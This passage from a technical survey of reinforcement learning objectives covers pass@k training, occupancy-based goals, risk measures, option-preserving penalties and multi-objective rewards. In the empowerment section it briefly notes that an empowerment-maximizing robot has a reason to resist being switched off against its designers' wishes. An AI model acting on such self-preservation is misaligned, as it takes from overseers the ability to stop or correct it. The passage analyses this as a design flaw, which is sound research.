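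Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version in which the agent can learn from earlier attempts. In their example, an agent has two attempts and a choice between a safe action, which gives 1/2 but fails with a small probability, and a risky one, which gives 1 a quarter of the time. If the safe action fails one time in ten, the best fixed plan is to try each action once, for an expected best score of 0.5875. An agent can get 0.6075 by starting with the safe action, then trying the risky one if the safe one worked and repeating the safe one if it failed. The gap is larger in other environments, where for large $k$ an adaptive agent can do about 1.24 times as well as any policy that depends only on the current state, the step and the attempt number.

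Poiani and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing its best return over several attempts needs to know only the current state, the best return from earlier attempts and the running return of the current attempt. They also prove that dropping either return can make the result worse. If an earlier attempt scored high, a risky move that fails doesn't lower the agent's best score. Whether the move is worthwhile also depends on how close the current attempt is to beating that score.

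Exact planning is NP-hard even with two attempts, because the number of possible running returns can double at every step. If one step offers 0 or 1/2, the next 0 or 1/4, and so on, twenty steps allow about a million different totals. Rounding the rewards to a grid lets the computation run in polynomial time. The designer can make the loss from rounding as small as they like, though a finer grid takes longer.

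An agent that can sample any action in any state also needs about $k$ times as many samples to find a nearly optimal policy for max@k as for summed reward, because rare successes matter more when there are many attempts. With 100 attempts, raising a success chance from 1 percent to 1.1 percent makes a noticeable difference to the final score, but detecting such a small change takes on the order of 10,000 samples. With a single attempt, detecting an equally important difference takes on the order of 100. Poiani and colleagues prove that the factor of $k$ is unavoidable and that their algorithm needs no more than this when high accuracy is required.

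### Training language models for several tries

Language models usually make their attempts independently, and several research teams have trained them for pass@k directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments. Its method draws 16 answers to each problem and considers every group of $k$ among them. An answer earns credit for how much it raises the best score in its groups. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, it raises the best score in every group it belongs to. If eight are correct and $k=8$, each correct answer raises the best score in only about one in 800 of its groups, so problems that the model already solves half the time hardly affect training.

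This credit is never negative, which makes the training signal noisier than necessary. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, instead take the average best score of the groups that contain an answer and subtract that of the groups that don't. With three answers, one of them correct, and $k=2$, the credits change from 1, 0 and 0 to 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The new credits sum to zero in every batch, and the expected direction of the update stays the same. This cut the variance of the updates by 77.4 percent on average for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Success within 256 attempts, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, improved by 2.4 percent for that model and by 5.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

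The next table compares ordinary training with training for $k=8$ in Walder and Karkhanis's experiments. It shows the percentage of held-out problems solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and test | One attempt, ordinary training | One attempt, trained for k = 8 | 16 attempts, ordinary training | 16 attempts, trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
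| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, the models got better with 16 attempts and slightly worse with one. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern with $k=4$. Training for four attempts generally gave better results on pass@4, while ordinary training did slightly better on the mean. The loss on single attempts matters because users can't always make many attempts, and some problems have no reliable automatic check.

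It isn't obvious why there should be a loss at all, since raising $p$ on a problem raises both measures. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, locate the conflict between problems. The gradient of pass@k weights each problem by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k=8$, the weight is 3.8 on a problem the model solves 10 percent of the time and less than one millionth on a problem it solves 90 percent of the time. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with the hard ones may hurt performance on the easy ones. Suppose half the problems are hard, and an update raises the success rate on them from 5 to 7 percent but lowers it on the easy ones from 90 to 85 percent. Average pass@8 rises from 67 to 72 percent, while average success on a single attempt falls from 47.5 to 46 percent. Barakat and colleagues prove that a small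 enough update for pass@k lowers single-attempt success whenever the gradients of the two objectives conflict. They conflict only if the heavily weighted problems interfere with the rest, so the loss isn't inevitable.

The puzzles in the last two rows of the table show the opposite effect. They come from the easy part of a public set of visual reasoning tasks. Ordinary training stalled on them, and Gemma2-9B found at least one correct solution to only 12 percent of its training puzzles. Training for $k=8$ raised this to 84 percent and also greatly improved success on a single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis think this is because rewarding the best of a group encourages the model to explore. Rewarding varied answers directly brought much smaller gains, even with the best of several settings.

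A designer who cares only about single attempts may therefore still want to begin with a best-of-$k$ objective. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model for $k=8$ during the first 1500 steps and for $k=1$ after that. It did better than a model trained for $k=1$ throughout at every number of attempts above one, and no worse with a single attempt.

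## Goals about coverage and about available options

Some goals concern how a policy spreads its behaviour over many possible runs, or what the agent could have done but didn't. Such goals can't be judged from a single history, even one that combines several attempts, as in best-of-$k$ objectives.

### Scoring the occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends, on average, in each state-action pair:

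$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that spends its first step in room A and every later step in room B has an occupancy of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

As noted earlier, a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its visits, so it is linear in these shares:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$$

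If each step in A gives a reward of 5 and each step in B gives a reward of 1, the formula gives $10\times(0.5+0.9)=14$. Adding up the discounted rewards directly also gives $5+9=14$.

A *general-utility objective* replaces this weighted sum with any function $f(d_\pi)$. If a designer wants an agent to cover its environment evenly, $f$ can be the entropy of the shares of time spent in each state,

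$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$$

which is highest when all the shares are equal. To make an agent imitate a demonstrator with occupancy $d_E$, the designer can minimize the squared distance between $d_\pi$ and $d_E$.

A single choice between two actions shows how these goals differ from maximizing summed reward. Suppose an agent goes left with probability $p$ and otherwise right, then stays in the room it enters. The entropy of its occupancy is 0 bits if $p$ is 0 or 1, 0.47 bits if $p=0.9$, and 1 bit if $p=0.5$, so $p=0.5$ maximizes entropy. With fixed rewards, the expected return is linear in $p$, so it is either constant or highest at $p=0$ or $p=1$. No fixed reward can therefore make $p=0.5$ the only optimum.

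A history utility has the same problem. If the two possible histories have utilities $u_L$ and $u_R$, the expected utility is $p\,u_L+(1-p)\,u_R$, which is again a straight line in $p$. Adding memory to the state, which helped in the courier example, therefore doesn't help here. The preference for even coverage violates the independence axiom, because "always left" and "always right" are equally bad, yet an even mixture of them is better than either.

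In larger environments, the achievable occupancies form a polytope (a shape with flat sides) because they only have to satisfy linear equations. These equations require the share of time in each state to equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that arrives from other states. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. But a curved function such as entropy can have its only maximum in the interior, where the policy chooses actions at random.

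Memory does not help with these goals, because every policy with memory has the same occupancy as some policy without it. The memoryless policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/d(s)$, where $d$ is the occupancy of the policy with memory. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses this equivalence, which is a standard result.

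But the occupancy also discards the order of events. Suppose two couriers each make two trips. One goes to A and B, in either order with equal probability. The other goes to A twice or B twice, with equal probability. On each trip, both go to A half the time, so they have the same occupancy, although the first always visits both places and the second never does. No function of the occupancy can tell them apart, so a general-utility objective can't express the goal of visiting both places, which a four-state reward machine can express. Neither the class of history utilities nor the class of general-utility objectives contains the other.

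### A reward that keeps changing

If the environment is small and fully known, maximizing a concave $f$ over the polytope is a standard convex optimization problem. In a large or unknown environment, the agent has to search among policies instead, and the problem is no longer convex. Hazan and colleagues show that entropy isn't concave in the policy, even though it is concave in the occupancy.

Their solution is to use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm repeatedly, with a different reward each time. Each round has four steps:

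1. Estimate the occupancy of the current policy.
2. Set the reward for each state to the gradient of $f$ at that occupancy. For entropy, this is $-\log d(s)$ plus a constant, so rarely visited states pay more.
3. Find a policy that nearly maximizes this reward.
4. Add that policy to the current mixture with a small weight.

Suppose the agent with two rooms starts at 90 percent left and 10 percent right, and each new policy gets a weight of 0.2. The rewards are at first 0.15 for left and 3.32 for right, so the new policy always goes right. The share for left falls to 72 percent, then 58, then 46. Left then has the higher reward, and the next round raises its share to 57 percent. The share keeps crossing 50 percent, and smaller weights keep it closer to 50.

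Hazan and colleagues prove that, for objectives with a well-behaved gradient, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value grows only as $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of states. Entropy's gradient grows without bound as a state's share of visits approaches zero, so they smooth entropy slightly. The bound then grows with the number of states and with $1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 25 million rounds, too many for the guarantee to be useful in practice at that accuracy.

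Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, describe a whole family of such methods as a game between two players. For a convex $f$ that the designer wants to minimize,

$$\min_{d}f(d)=\min_{d}\max_{\lambda}\big[\lambda\cdot d-f^*(\lambda)\big]$$

where $f^*(\lambda)$ is the highest value of $\lambda\cdot y-f(y)$ over all $y$. One player chooses the costs $\lambda$. For fixed costs, the other player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $-\lambda$. If both players use good learning algorithms, the average occupancy over $K$ rounds gets within about $1/\sqrt K$ of the optimum.

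In the imitation example, the reward is proportional to $d_E-d_\pi$. If the demonstrator spends a third of its time in room A and two thirds in room B, and the agent splits its time equally between them, the agent gets a negative reward in A and a positive one in B. The game also covers constraints and several existing imitation methods. Zahavy and colleagues find that one of these, GAIL, has the same formula as DIAYN, a method for discovering varied skills, but GAIL minimizes the difference between occupancies while DIAYN maximizes it. Maximizing a convex function isn't a convex problem, so the guarantee applies only to GAIL.

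The result supports the slogan in the paper's title, that reward is enough, only in a limited sense. An algorithm that maximizes rewards can solve the problem, but Zahavy and colleagues prove that a fixed reward is not enough to state it. In the two-room example, even the rewards at the solution of the game make left and right equally good, so "always left" is optimal too. The even split comes from the sequence of rewards and from averaging the policies, and computing those rewards requires knowing $f$. The result therefore doesn't support the reward hypothesis if "reward" means a fixed function of the latest step.

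### The finite-trials problem

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of policies, from which one is drawn at random at the start of each run and followed throughout. In the two-room example, the agent always goes left in half of its runs and always goes right in the other half, so it covers both rooms across many runs but only one room in any single run.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this mismatch affects most work on general-utility objectives. Let $d_n$ be the share of time in each state over $n$ actual runs. The usual objective averages the shares first and then applies $f$, while a designer who gets only $n$ runs cares about the average score of those runs:

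$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[d_n]\big)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[f(d_n)\big]$$

If $f$ is linear, as it is for summed reward, applying $f$ to the average distribution of visited states gives the same value as averaging $f$ over individual runs. For entropy, the first value is at least as high as the second, so the usual objective, which uses the average distribution, can overstate how well a single run will go.

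Now suppose the agent makes ten trips from a junction, each to the left or the right room. The table shows three policies, with all trips counting equally. Its figures were calculated for this report.

| Policy | Entropy of the average shares | Average entropy of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a side once and keep it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Flip a coin before every trip | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Alternate | 1 bit | 1 bit |

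The usual objective gives them the same score. If each run has to cover both rooms, alternating is best, which requires the agent to remember its last trip.

Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimizing the usual objective when only $n$ runs count. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}}$$

for runs of $T$ steps in an environment with $S$ states, where $L$ limits how fast $f$ can change. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, so the problem disappears if a designer pools enough runs. It doesn't show that the loss is large for small $n$. With three states, six steps and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about $146L$ for a single run, although no two occupancies can differ in value by more than $2L$. It says nothing useful until $n$ exceeds about 5300.

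The experiments provide evidence that the loss matters. They compare the best single-run policy with the best policy for the usual objective in three tiny environments. In the exploration task, the single-run policy covered the states evenly in every six-step run, while the other policy chose at random and sometimes covered them unevenly. In a twelve-step imitation task, the single-run policy matched the demonstrator's shares exactly every time, and the other didn't. The single-run policy also did better in a task with risky investments. Mutti and colleagues chose these environments to illustrate the gap, so the results don't indicate how large it is in typical applications.

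Scoring each run by its own coverage turns the goal back into a history utility, so state augmentation works again, but it again greatly increases the number of states. Mutti and colleagues use the full history as the state, which gives about $7\times10^{23}$ histories for three states and 50 steps. If all steps count equally, the agent can instead record how often it has visited each state, which leaves only 1326 possible records at the end. With 100 states, however, there are about $10^{40}$. A goal about the average over all runs is therefore much easier to compute than the same goal for a single run.

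Whether to measure average coverage across runs or coverage within a single run depends on what the runs are for. If someone later pools the data an agent collects over thousands of exploratory runs, only the average coverage matters. If a robot inspects a building once, it matters little that other runs would have covered the rooms it missed.

### Risk across runs

Two policies with the same average single-run score can still differ in how bad their worst runs are. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, address this by applying a risk measure, of the kind earlier used on returns, to the coverage or imitation score of each run. They treat the score as a cost $z$, with lower being better, and minimize the *entropic risk measure*

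$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta z}\big]$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes the average cost. As $\beta$ grows, the worst runs dominate.

In their opening example, a robot has to explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but may break down on the way to the third. The numbers here are the author's own. Suppose alternating between the two safe rooms always gives 1 bit of entropy, which counts as a cost of −1. Trying for the third room gives 1.58 bits nine times in ten, and 0 bits the other time, when the robot breaks down. With $\beta=1$, the risky plan has a risk-adjusted cost of −1.26, so it is better than the safe plan. With $\beta=4$, its cost is −0.57, so the safe plan is better.

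Santos and colleagues find good policies by adding the agent's running occupancy to the state and assigning the whole cost at the end of the run. Truncating an infinite run to $H$ steps makes the resulting policy worse by at most $8L\gamma^H$, or about $0.04L$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=50$. There are too many augmented states to list, so the agent plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible continuations from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. The method approaches the best achievable value as the number of simulations goes to infinity.

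In one experiment, the agent explores a 10 × 10 grid in which it can get stuck on difficult terrain. In another, it tries to imitate a demonstrator that crossed the same terrain without getting stuck. The table shows the costs over 128 runs.

| Task | β | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even coverage | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| Even coverage | 1000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Imitation | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
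| Imitation | 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

Greater caution roughly halved the worst cost in both tasks but nearly doubled the average cost. In a third task, where the agent fetches two resources from an area with enemies, the most cautious setting prevented every defeat, but in 82 percent of runs the agent returned with nothing or with only the less important resource. Santos and colleagues could check their method against an exact solution only for ordinary summed costs, where the results matched closely. For the other objectives, the experiments show that $\beta$ works as intended but don't show how close the policies are to the best possible ones.

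### Goals about what is possible

The goal "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to avoid places from which it couldn't return, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such goals *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. The agent's history of observations and actions may not show whether it achieved a modal goal. If a robot walks through a door and never tries to return, its history can be the same whether or not the door locked behind it.

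Linear temporal logic can't express this goal because its formulas describe only what happens along a single history. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic can express it because they also describe the other ways a run could continue.

Formally, a *modal reward* is a function

$$R^{\Diamond}(s,a,p)$$

that depends on the environment's transition probabilities $p$ as well as on the state and action. For example, it could give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the start is unreachable.

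Skalse and Abate prove that for any single known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward. The proof inserts the known $p$ into the modal reward function. They also prove that no ordinary reward does this in every environment unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, meaning that its dependence on $p$ makes no difference to the ranking. This second result follows directly from the definition of "vacuous", so its importance depends mostly on the examples of modal rewards that aren't vacuous. If a door locks in one building and stays open in another, stepping through it should be bad in the first and harmless in the second, but an ordinary reward must assign the step the same score in both.

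A designer could write a reward for only the building the robot will work in, but Skalse and Abate argue that this, as with risk-averse goals, requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Here, the designer would need a list of every state from which the robot can return. The limitation is therefore serious for unknown environments but only inconvenient for well-understood ones.

Modal goals may also be safer than their ordinary counterparts. An agent trained in a simulator to avoid unsafe states may still pass very close to them, and the simulator may be slightly wrong about where they begin. The modal goal of never entering a state from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors.

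Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn modal goals without a map. The designer supplies some side tasks, which they call *affordances*, each with its own reward and discount factor. The agent learns the highest value $V_i^*(s)$ it could achieve on each side task from each state, and the main reward may depend on these values. To discourage states close to danger, a side task can pay 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the main reward can be

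$$R(s,a,s')-V_1^*(s')$$

where $R$ describes the main task. If a run ends on entering an unsafe state and the agent can reach one for certain, the penalty is 1 when it is one step away and 0.24 when it is five steps away.

The agent learns all the values at once. It uses every move to update its estimates for the side tasks, as if it were pursuing them, and computes the main reward from those estimates. The computed reward becomes more accurate as the estimates improve. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small environments, but they haven't implemented it or proved convergence. They also worry that an agent pursuing the main task may explore too little to learn the side tasks well.

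Their formula for being able to return has another weakness. It multiplies the main reward by a number between 0 and 1 that is 0 where return is impossible. This works if the main reward is positive. But if the main reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, it becomes 0 in a state with no way back, so the agent has a reason to trap itself (this observation is the author's own). Subtracting a penalty for such states avoids the problem.

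### Preserving options or increasing them

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) puts a similar idea into practice. Alex Turner, whose theorems about keeping options open came up earlier, developed it with colleagues to limit an agent's side effects. The designer chooses $k$ auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent maximizes

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

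Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best expected return on auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent is penalized for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals, even though it never pursues them.

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much control an agent has over its future. The empowerment of a state over $n$ steps is

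$$E_n(s)=\max_q\, I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)$$

where $q$ is a probability distribution over sequences of $n$ actions, $S_n$ is the state they lead to, and $I$ is the number of bits that this state reveals about the actions. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly $n$ steps. Randomness that the agent can't influence adds nothing, just as coin flips add nothing for an agent that seeks information gain.

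The two measures can give different results. In an example constructed for this report, a robot can reach four of a building's eight rooms. Breaking a ladder would cut it off from two of those four, and taking a master key would open the other four. Each room has one auxiliary reward, worth 1 if the robot can reach the room and 0 if not, and $\lambda=1$. For empowerment, the only outcome that counts is which room the robot ends up in.

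| Action | Rooms within reach | Empowerment afterwards | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Break the ladder | 2 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Take the key | 8 | 3 bits | 0.5 |

Both measures discourage breaking the ladder. An agent that maximizes empowerment takes the key, but AUP penalizes taking the key even more than breaking the ladder, because its formula treats gains and losses of ability alike. Penalizing gains is useful if the designer worries about agents acquiring power, but it also hinders legitimate work. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery that requires the key, it makes the delivery only when $\lambda$ is below 2. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to taking the key.

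Maximizing empowerment turns a convergent instrumental goal into a final one. A robot has zero empowerment when it is switched off, so a robot that maximizes empowerment has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its designers want. Empowerment is also hard to compute exactly, since four actions allow about a million sequences over ten steps. AUP, by contrast, needs only one extra set of values for each auxiliary reward.

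*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in large, randomly generated levels based on the Game of Life. With a single randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task with modest overhead and avoided many side effects. The designer didn't have to list those side effects in advance, which is encouraging. But a random auxiliary reward protects only the things it depends on. If none of the robot's auxiliary rewards involves the rooms above the ladder, AUP doesn't penalize the robot for breaking the ladder.

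Both measures also count only the agent's own options. A robot that can fly loses no options by removing the only ladder, even if that strands someone upstairs.

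## Several objectives at once and incomplete preferences

A designer who wants a robot to do its work and also leave people a way down from upstairs has two objectives. An autonomous taxi, an example from Bowling and colleagues, has at least three, since it has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. The designer can keep such objectives apart by giving the agent a *vector reward*, which is a list of $k$ numbers at each step:

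$$\mathbf R(s,a)=\big(R_1(s,a),\dots,R_k(s,a)\big)$$

Each policy $\pi$ then has $k$ expected returns, $J_1(\pi),\dots,J_k(\pi)$, and the designer needs a rule that turns them into a single ranking of policies.

### Four rules for a vector reward

Skalse and Abate give four examples of such rules:

- *Lexicographic priority* ranks policies by $J_1$, uses $J_2$ only to break exact ties, and so on down the list.
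- *Best worst case* ranks policies by the lowest of their $k$ returns.
- *Thresholds met* counts how many returns reach a chosen threshold.
- *Constrained maximization* ranks policies by $J_2$ if their $J_1$ is at least $c$. Policies that miss $c$ come below all of these, in order of $J_1$.

The rules can disagree completely. In the author's own example, a taxi has four driving styles, and each rule favours a different one.

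| Driving style | Safety | Timeliness | Energy saving | Best according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 9 | 2 | 3 | Lexicographic priority, safety first |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | Best worst case |
| Economical | 4 | 7 | 7 | Number of returns that reach 7 |
| Brisk | 6 | 8 | 1 | Timeliness, if safety is at least 6 |

The most common rule in practice is a weighted sum. With equal weights, the economical style has the highest total, 18. No weights make the balanced style the best of the four. The balanced style beats the economical one only if safety gets more than two thirds of the weight, but then the very cautious style scores more than 6 and the balanced one only 5.

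### Which rules a single reward can replace

*Scalarization* replaces the reward vector, and the rule that ranks policies by it, with one reward function that ranks all policies the same way in the same environment and with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can do this only if some weighted sum $w_1R_1+\dots+w_kR_k$ of the original rewards does too.

This is because every expected return is linear in the policy's occupancy measure. These rules depend only on the $k$ returns, so two policies with the same $k$ returns must tie, and the single reward must give them the same value. A linear function that stays constant whenever $k$ other linear functions do is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

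Skalse and Abate's theorem resembles a 1955 result in welfare economics by John Harsanyi. Suppose that each member of a group and the group as a whole satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace the members with objectives. Their version also covers infinitely many histories and requires only the lotteries that policies can produce. Neither theorem guarantees positive weights, so the group's utility could fall as one member's utility rises.

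None of the four rules can be scalarized, apart from degenerate cases in which the rule has almost nothing to do:

- Lexicographic priority is an exception if any two of the rewards that distinguish between policies at all rank them either identically or in exactly opposite orders. Only the highest-priority one of these then matters.
- Best worst case is an exception if the same reward gives the lowest return for every policy.
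- Counting thresholds is an exception if no policy can change whether any threshold is met.
- Constrained maximization is an exception if both rewards rank policies identically, if no policy gets above $c$, or if none falls below it.

These results concern the ranking of all policies. If the goal is only to make the lexicographically best policy optimal, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety achieves this in any finite environment. It still ranks some other policies incorrectly. With a weight of 1000 on safety, for example, giving up 0.0005 of safety for one extra unit of timeliness raises a policy's rank, but under lexicographic priority the same trade lowers it.

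The balanced style also looks worse if the taxi may choose its style at random. Driving very cautiously on 30 percent of days and economically on the rest gives expected scores of 5.5, 5.5 and 5.8, which beats the balanced style on every objective. In general, randomizing between policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected scores. Any policy that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another is then optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives, although other policies may tie with it.

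Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent that follows the best-worst-case rule may need to remember how much of each reward it has collected. As with even coverage, the agent needs this memory only if each individual run has to be balanced.

### Constraints and the independence axiom

Constrained problems are common in engineering, and they show clearly which axiom such goals violate. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent takes two actions, each L or R. It maximizes the expected total of a base reward $r_1$ while keeping the expected total of a second reward $r_2$ from being negative. The payoffs below were chosen for this report.

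| History | Total $r_1$ | Total $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 1 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let lottery A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has an expected $r_2$ of 0.5 and meets the constraint. B has an expected $r_2$ of −1 and doesn't meet it, so the agent prefers A.

Mixing each of them half and half with RR reverses the agent's preference. The mixture with A has an expected $r_1$ of 0.25 and an expected $r_2$ of 0.75. The mixture with B has an expected $r_1$ of 2 and an expected $r_2$ of exactly 0. Both meet the constraint, and the agent prefers the mixture with B. This reversal violates independence, and it happens because the surplus of $r_2$ in RR makes up for the shortfall in LL.

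The same payoffs violate continuity. RL is better than RR, and RR is better than LL. But any mixture of RL and LL with even a tiny chance of LL has a negative expected $r_2$, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as RR. (Bowling and colleagues illustrate continuity with the same environment, but that example requires RR to break the constraint, which contradicts their example for independence.)

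A weighted sum comes close to solving the constrained problem. Under the constraint, the agent does best by choosing LL and RR with equal probability. With the reward $r_1+2r_2$, LL and RR are both worth 2 and the other two histories are worth 1, so the even mixture is optimal. But always choosing LL is also optimal, and it breaks the constraint. The designer therefore has to add the constraint separately. This takes little computation in a small, known environment, where the whole problem is a linear program.

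Whether the reversal is irrational depends on what the constraint is for. If $r_2$ is an energy budget that the operator balances over many runs, it makes sense for a saving in one run to offset a deficit in another. If $r_2$ measures harm to passengers, the designer probably wants every run to meet the constraint. Ranking policies first by their probability of breaking the constraint, and then by $r_1$, satisfies independence and violates only continuity.

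### Objectives with different discount rates

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that can work or play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

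| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. As a result it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that, in general, no aggregate ranking of plans avoids this problem if it satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, ranks two plans equally whenever every objective does, gives each objective some influence, and is dynamically consistent, which the agent above is not. The objectives may have any discount factors.

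Consider discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 with equal starting weights. If $V_1'$ and $V_2'$ are the two values from the next step on, the total value of a plan is

$$R_1+R_2+0.9\,V_1'+0.99\,V_2'$$

An agent that keeps to its plan must therefore rank continuations by $V_1'+1.1\,V_2'$. A Markov reward on the original states would reset the weights, so the agent would rank them by $V_1'+V_2'$ instead. A change that raises $V_1'$ by 1 and lowers $V_2'$ by 0.95 reduces the first sum by 0.045 but increases the second by 0.05. The relative weight of the patient objective grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, to about 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty, so no fixed Markov reward can represent both objectives.

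For this repair, the agent only has to store one number per objective, which it multiplies by that objective's discount factor at each step. In the work example, the weights after one step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working right away is now worth 2.70, and playing once more and then working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned.

But consistency means that the initial weights determine all later choices. This is a drawback if the agent serves several generations of people, or if its owner's preferences change. Pitis suggests resetting the weights every $N$ steps or letting the old weights fade gradually. The resulting loss can be small. For example, an agent that plays once and then works for 30 steps already gets about 3.09, whatever it does afterwards, which is more than it would get by working forever.

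The theorem doesn't apply if all objectives share one discount factor. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount factor that a designer could impose on all of them. If a designer did impose one, a household robot serving two people who differ in patience would have to overrule at least one person's time preference.

### Is a single reward enough?

In the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward, by which they meant a single number. Their best argument is that many abilities are useful for almost any demanding goal. A squirrel that maximized its survival time would have to recognize food, remember where it hid some and anticipate its rivals, even if nobody rewarded it for perception, memory or social intelligence themselves.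 They also held that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are the general case, since a single reward is a vector of length one. They point out that weighted sums can miss some trade-offs and can't represent lexicographic priorities. The calculations above weaken this point if an agent may randomize and only its best policy matters, but not if single runs or the whole ranking of policies matter.

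Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. Suppose the taxi has learned separate values for the safety, timeliness and energy saving of each driving style, and its owner raises the weight of safety to 80 percent and sets the other two at 10 percent each. The taxi can immediately calculate that the very cautious style now scores 7.7 and the economical one 4.6. A taxi that has learned only the old weighted total can't separate the three values and has to learn again from experience.

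This is a good reason for an agent to learn about its objectives separately, but it doesn't show that the agent needs more than one number to choose an action, since the taxi still maximizes a weighted sum at any given moment. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have no single primary objective, and that they must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. Pitis's theorem strengthens this point, because a fixed reward can't combine objectives that matter over different periods.

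The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can produce some abilities, such as imitation and the acquisition of knowledge. But a reward could produce a very intelligent agent and still be unable to express what its designer wants from it. Scalarization theorems are about what a reward can express, so they don't refute the claim that a reward can produce intelligence.

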